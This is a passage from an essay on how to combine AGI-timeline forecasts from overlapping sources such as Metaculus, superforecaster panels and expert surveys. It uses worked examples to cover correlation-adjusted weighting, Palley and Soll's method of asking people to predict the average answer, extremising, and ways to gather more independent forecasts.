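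Todd's review for 80,000 Hours compares forecasts from company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety. He puts "some weight on all the groups" without giving numbers, and concludes that many experts find AGI before 2030 realistic while many others expect it much later. He doesn't adjust for overlap, but he notes that three of the groups may share an error. Metaculus users, superforecasters and Samotsvety's members all earned their reputations on short-term questions about current events, and this skill may not carry over to a distant and unprecedented event. If it doesn't, all three lose much of their credibility.

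A third summary is a public website that charts forecasts from several platforms. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard*, which describes the site as of February 2026, lists three questions from Metaculus and one each from Manifold and Kalshi. It gives no weights and mentions no adjustment for overlap. A simple average of the five would give Metaculus 60% of the weight only because it has more questions on the subject. Three of the five questions, one from each platform, are about passing a Turing test. If AI can pass one long before it can do most people's jobs, all three will give dates that are too early for AGI, even if the platforms have no users in common.

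### Grouping and weighting

The simplest correction is to average related sources first and then average the groups. This works well if sources within a group make nearly the same errors, the groups' errors are unrelated, and the groups are about equally accurate.

It's often unclear which sources belong together. Suppose a summary includes the XPT's superforecasters, LEAP's superforecasters, LEAP's experts and ESPAI. If we group by type of participant, each source gets a quarter of the weight. If we group by study, the two LEAP panels share a third, and the XPT's weight rises to a third even though its forecasts date from 2022.

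With estimates of the correlations between errors, we can calculate the best weights directly. Suppose that sources A, B and C each have a typical error of 10 years, that A's and B's errors correlate at 0.9, and that C's are independent of both. A and B should get the same weight, $a$, which leaves $1-2a$ for C. As a multiple of one source's variance, the variance of the combined error is

$$2a^2(1+0.9) + (1-2a)^2.$$

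This is smallest when $a = 4/15.6$, so the best weights are about 0.26 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.49 for C. The general formula is

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

The typical error with these weights is 7.0 years. Grouping A with B gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the typical error is also about 7.0 years. An equal-weight average of the three has a typical error of 7.3 years, but someone who assumed that all three sources were independent would expect 5.8 years. In this example, ignoring overlap reduces accuracy only slightly but makes the forecaster much too confident.

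For AGI, we have to guess these correlations. The correlations between sources' errors on next year's benchmarks are a rough guide, but sources could make similar errors about benchmarks and different ones about AGI, or the reverse. A bad guess often has little effect on the weights. If C's errors actually correlate with A's and B's at 0.6, the best weights are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47, almost the same as before, but the typical error rises from 7.0 to 8.9 years. A careful summary would include results for several plausible correlations and show how much the uncertainty changes.

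The best weights are much more sensitive to the assumed correlation when sources differ in accuracy. Suppose one source forecasts 2040 with a typical error of 10 years, and another forecasts 2050 with a typical error of 20 years. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the second source's best weight is −0.57, and the combined forecast is 2034, earlier than either of them. This makes sense if both sources usually miss in the same direction and the second misses by more. But if the true correlation is 0.3, the best combined forecast is 2041, so assuming 0.9 shifts the forecast by seven years.

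Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out negative weights. With a correlation of 0.9, their rule would give the second source no weight, and the combined forecast would be 2040. I would do the same for AGI forecasts, since nobody knows the correlations well enough to justify a date outside the sources' range.

### Asking people to predict the average answer

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a method that needs no record of past errors. Each person makes a forecast and guesses the average forecast of everyone else. Each person knows that the others have seen the shared information but not that person's private information, so the guesses lean towards the shared information. The difference between the average forecast and the average guess shows how strongly the shared information has affected the crowd.

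Suppose three people have all seen a published forecast of 2040. Each also has a private estimate that is about as reliable as the published one, and answers halfway between the two. Ada's own forecast is 2042, and she uses it as her best estimate of the others' private estimates. She therefore expects their answers to average 2041, halfway between 2040 and 2042.

| Person | Published forecast | Private estimate | Own forecast | Guess at others' average |
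|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2040 | 2044 | 2042 | 2041 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2050 | 2045 | 2042.5 |
| Cleo | 2040 | 2056 | 2048 | 2044 |
| Average | 2040 | 2050 | 2045 | 2042.5 |

Someone who sees only the last two columns can work out the private estimates. Write $\bar f$ for the average forecast, $\bar g$ for the average guess, $s$ for the published forecast and $\bar p$ for the average private estimate. Then

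$$\bar f = \frac{s + \bar p}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar g = \frac{s + \bar f}{2},$$

and solving for $\bar p$ gives

$$\bar p = 3\bar f - 2\bar g = 6135 - 4085 = 2050.$$

*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) recommends this formula for general use. It makes sense for a large crowd, where errors in the private estimates mostly cancel and the published forecast should get little weight. With only three people, the published forecast should count as a fourth estimate, which brings the answer to 2047.5. Palley and Soll's more cautious "minimal" version, $2\bar f - \bar g$, also gives 2047.5 here.

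Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one with controlled information and two with real-world forecasts. Overall, the minimal version of its method could do significantly better than the crowd's average. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* also uses people's guesses about their peers, but to decide how much weight each person's forecast should get.

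The method depends on people knowing what they share. If AI researchers all make the same mistaken assumption and each thinks of it as their own judgement, it will affect their forecasts and guesses equally, and the formula won't remove it. People also tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, which brings their guesses closer to their own forecasts and makes the correction too small. Small mistakes in the guesses also matter because $3\bar f - 2\bar g$ doubles them. If the three people's average guess had been 2044, the answer would have been 2047 instead of 2050.

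The method is less suited to very small probabilities. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that it helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and less near 0% or 100%. Suppose a panel's members give AI an average 3% chance of causing human extinction, and their guesses of that average have a mean of 5%. The formula $3\bar f - 2\bar g$ then gives −1%, which is impossible.

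ESPAI and LEAP could add the second question fairly easily for dates. It would be less useful on Metaculus once the community prediction is visible, because users could look up the answer.

### When to push a forecast beyond the average

Averages can also be too cautious. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors who each say that a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. One has looked only at a scan and the other only at a blood test. Someone who knew both results would be more than 90% confident, but the average is 90%. If the patient had an even chance of being healthy before the tests, and the tests' errors are independent, the right answer is about 99%. If both doctors had looked at the same scan, 90% would be right.

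The doctors give the same two answers in both cases, so no method that uses only those answers can tell the cases apart. Satopää shows that this problem affects nearly all common ways of combining forecasts, including medians and the geometric mean that Epoch AI used. If forecasters interpret their information correctly, a combination that always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts will in practice lose some of that information.

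Satopää thinks the common claim among researchers that averages count shared information too many times isn't quite right. Suppose everyone would expect AGI in 2050 without further evidence. Three forecasters all learn a fact that justifies moving the date four years earlier, and each also learns a separate fact that justifies moving it another three. They all answer 2043, but someone who knew all four facts would say 2037. The average includes all four years from the shared fact but only three of the nine years from the private facts. Palley and Soll's method treats private information as rival estimates of the same date, so in that case the average does give the published forecast too much weight. Real forecasts probably include both kinds of information.

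Forecasters sometimes correct for lost private information by pushing an average probability towards 0 or 1 (extremising). For the two doctors, this is right if they used different tests, but not if they used the same one. The direction in which to push the average also depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose two sources each give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, based on completely separate evidence. If our estimate without that evidence was 1%, the combined probability is 55%. If it was 20%, both sources have given us evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined probability is 5%. If the sources instead relied on the same evidence, the combined probability stays at 10%.

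Extremising AI forecasts generally seems hard to justify. Many forecasters have read the same reports and seen the same benchmark results, but started with different beliefs. A modest adjustment could be reasonable if a source has relevant information that the others lack, such as unpublished results from an AI company, but the people combining the forecasts should be able to name that information.

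Publishing the original forecasts also lets readers try their own assumptions. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take human experts eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A simple average of the three would be about 2032, later than the median for either experts or superforecasters. A summary could list when each group answered, how the organisers recruited it and which published forecasts they showed it. This would take little work and would give readers some of the information that people needed to avoid double-counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

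### Collecting more independent forecasts

When people copy a published forecast, they leave out their private information, and a better formula for combining forecasts can't recover it. To keep that information, a platform can ask people for a forecast before showing them the crowd's. It could then let them revise, and publish an average of the first answers alongside the usual forecast.

Hiding the crowd's forecast permanently would probably make individual forecasts slightly worse, as it did in Da and Huang's experiment. Recording each person's answer before and after they see the crowd's forecast avoids this problem, but it takes more time, and some people may give a careless first answer knowing they can change it. Metaculus already hides the crowd's forecast on new questions for a while. For its long-running AGI question, it could ask each new forecaster for a date before showing the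 current median, though many would already know roughly what it is.

Surveys could also ask people which published forecasts they consulted and whether they did so before settling on an answer. The answers would be imperfect because people forget what influenced them and may prefer to say that they thought for themselves. A more specific question might help, such as how far panelists would move their AGI date if Metaculus's median suddenly became ten years later. A typical answer of two years would suggest that Metaculus has a noticeable but limited influence.

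Matching participants across studies would take little work. Organisers could use a shared secret key to convert email addresses to codes, then count the codes that appear on both lists, without exchanging the addresses. They would need participants' consent, and would miss people who used different addresses. They could then report each panel's median with and without the repeat participants. I wouldn't expect excluding them to change the medians much.

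Recruiting from outside the usual pools could do more to reduce errors the panels share. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge shared assumptions. They also recommend independent tests of the most influential forecasting models. It may be hard to find qualified people who are new to the debate. Sarma and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, on whom other people's forecasts often rely, for feedback on their own report.

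Adding a panel of outsiders can improve a combined forecast, even though outsiders may be less accurate. Suppose an existing panel has a typical error of 10 years. Averaging its forecast with that of an equally accurate panel from the same pool, whose errors correlate with the first panel's at 0.9, reduces the typical error to 9.7 years. Now suppose the second panel is instead made up of outsiders, with a typical error of 15 years and a correlation of 0.2. Giving the outsiders about a quarter of the weight reduces the error to 9.0 years, but giving them half reduces it only to 9.8, so most of the benefit depends on knowing roughly how accurate they are. An organiser could find out by first asking them shorter-term questions about AI, before showing them anyone else's forecasts.
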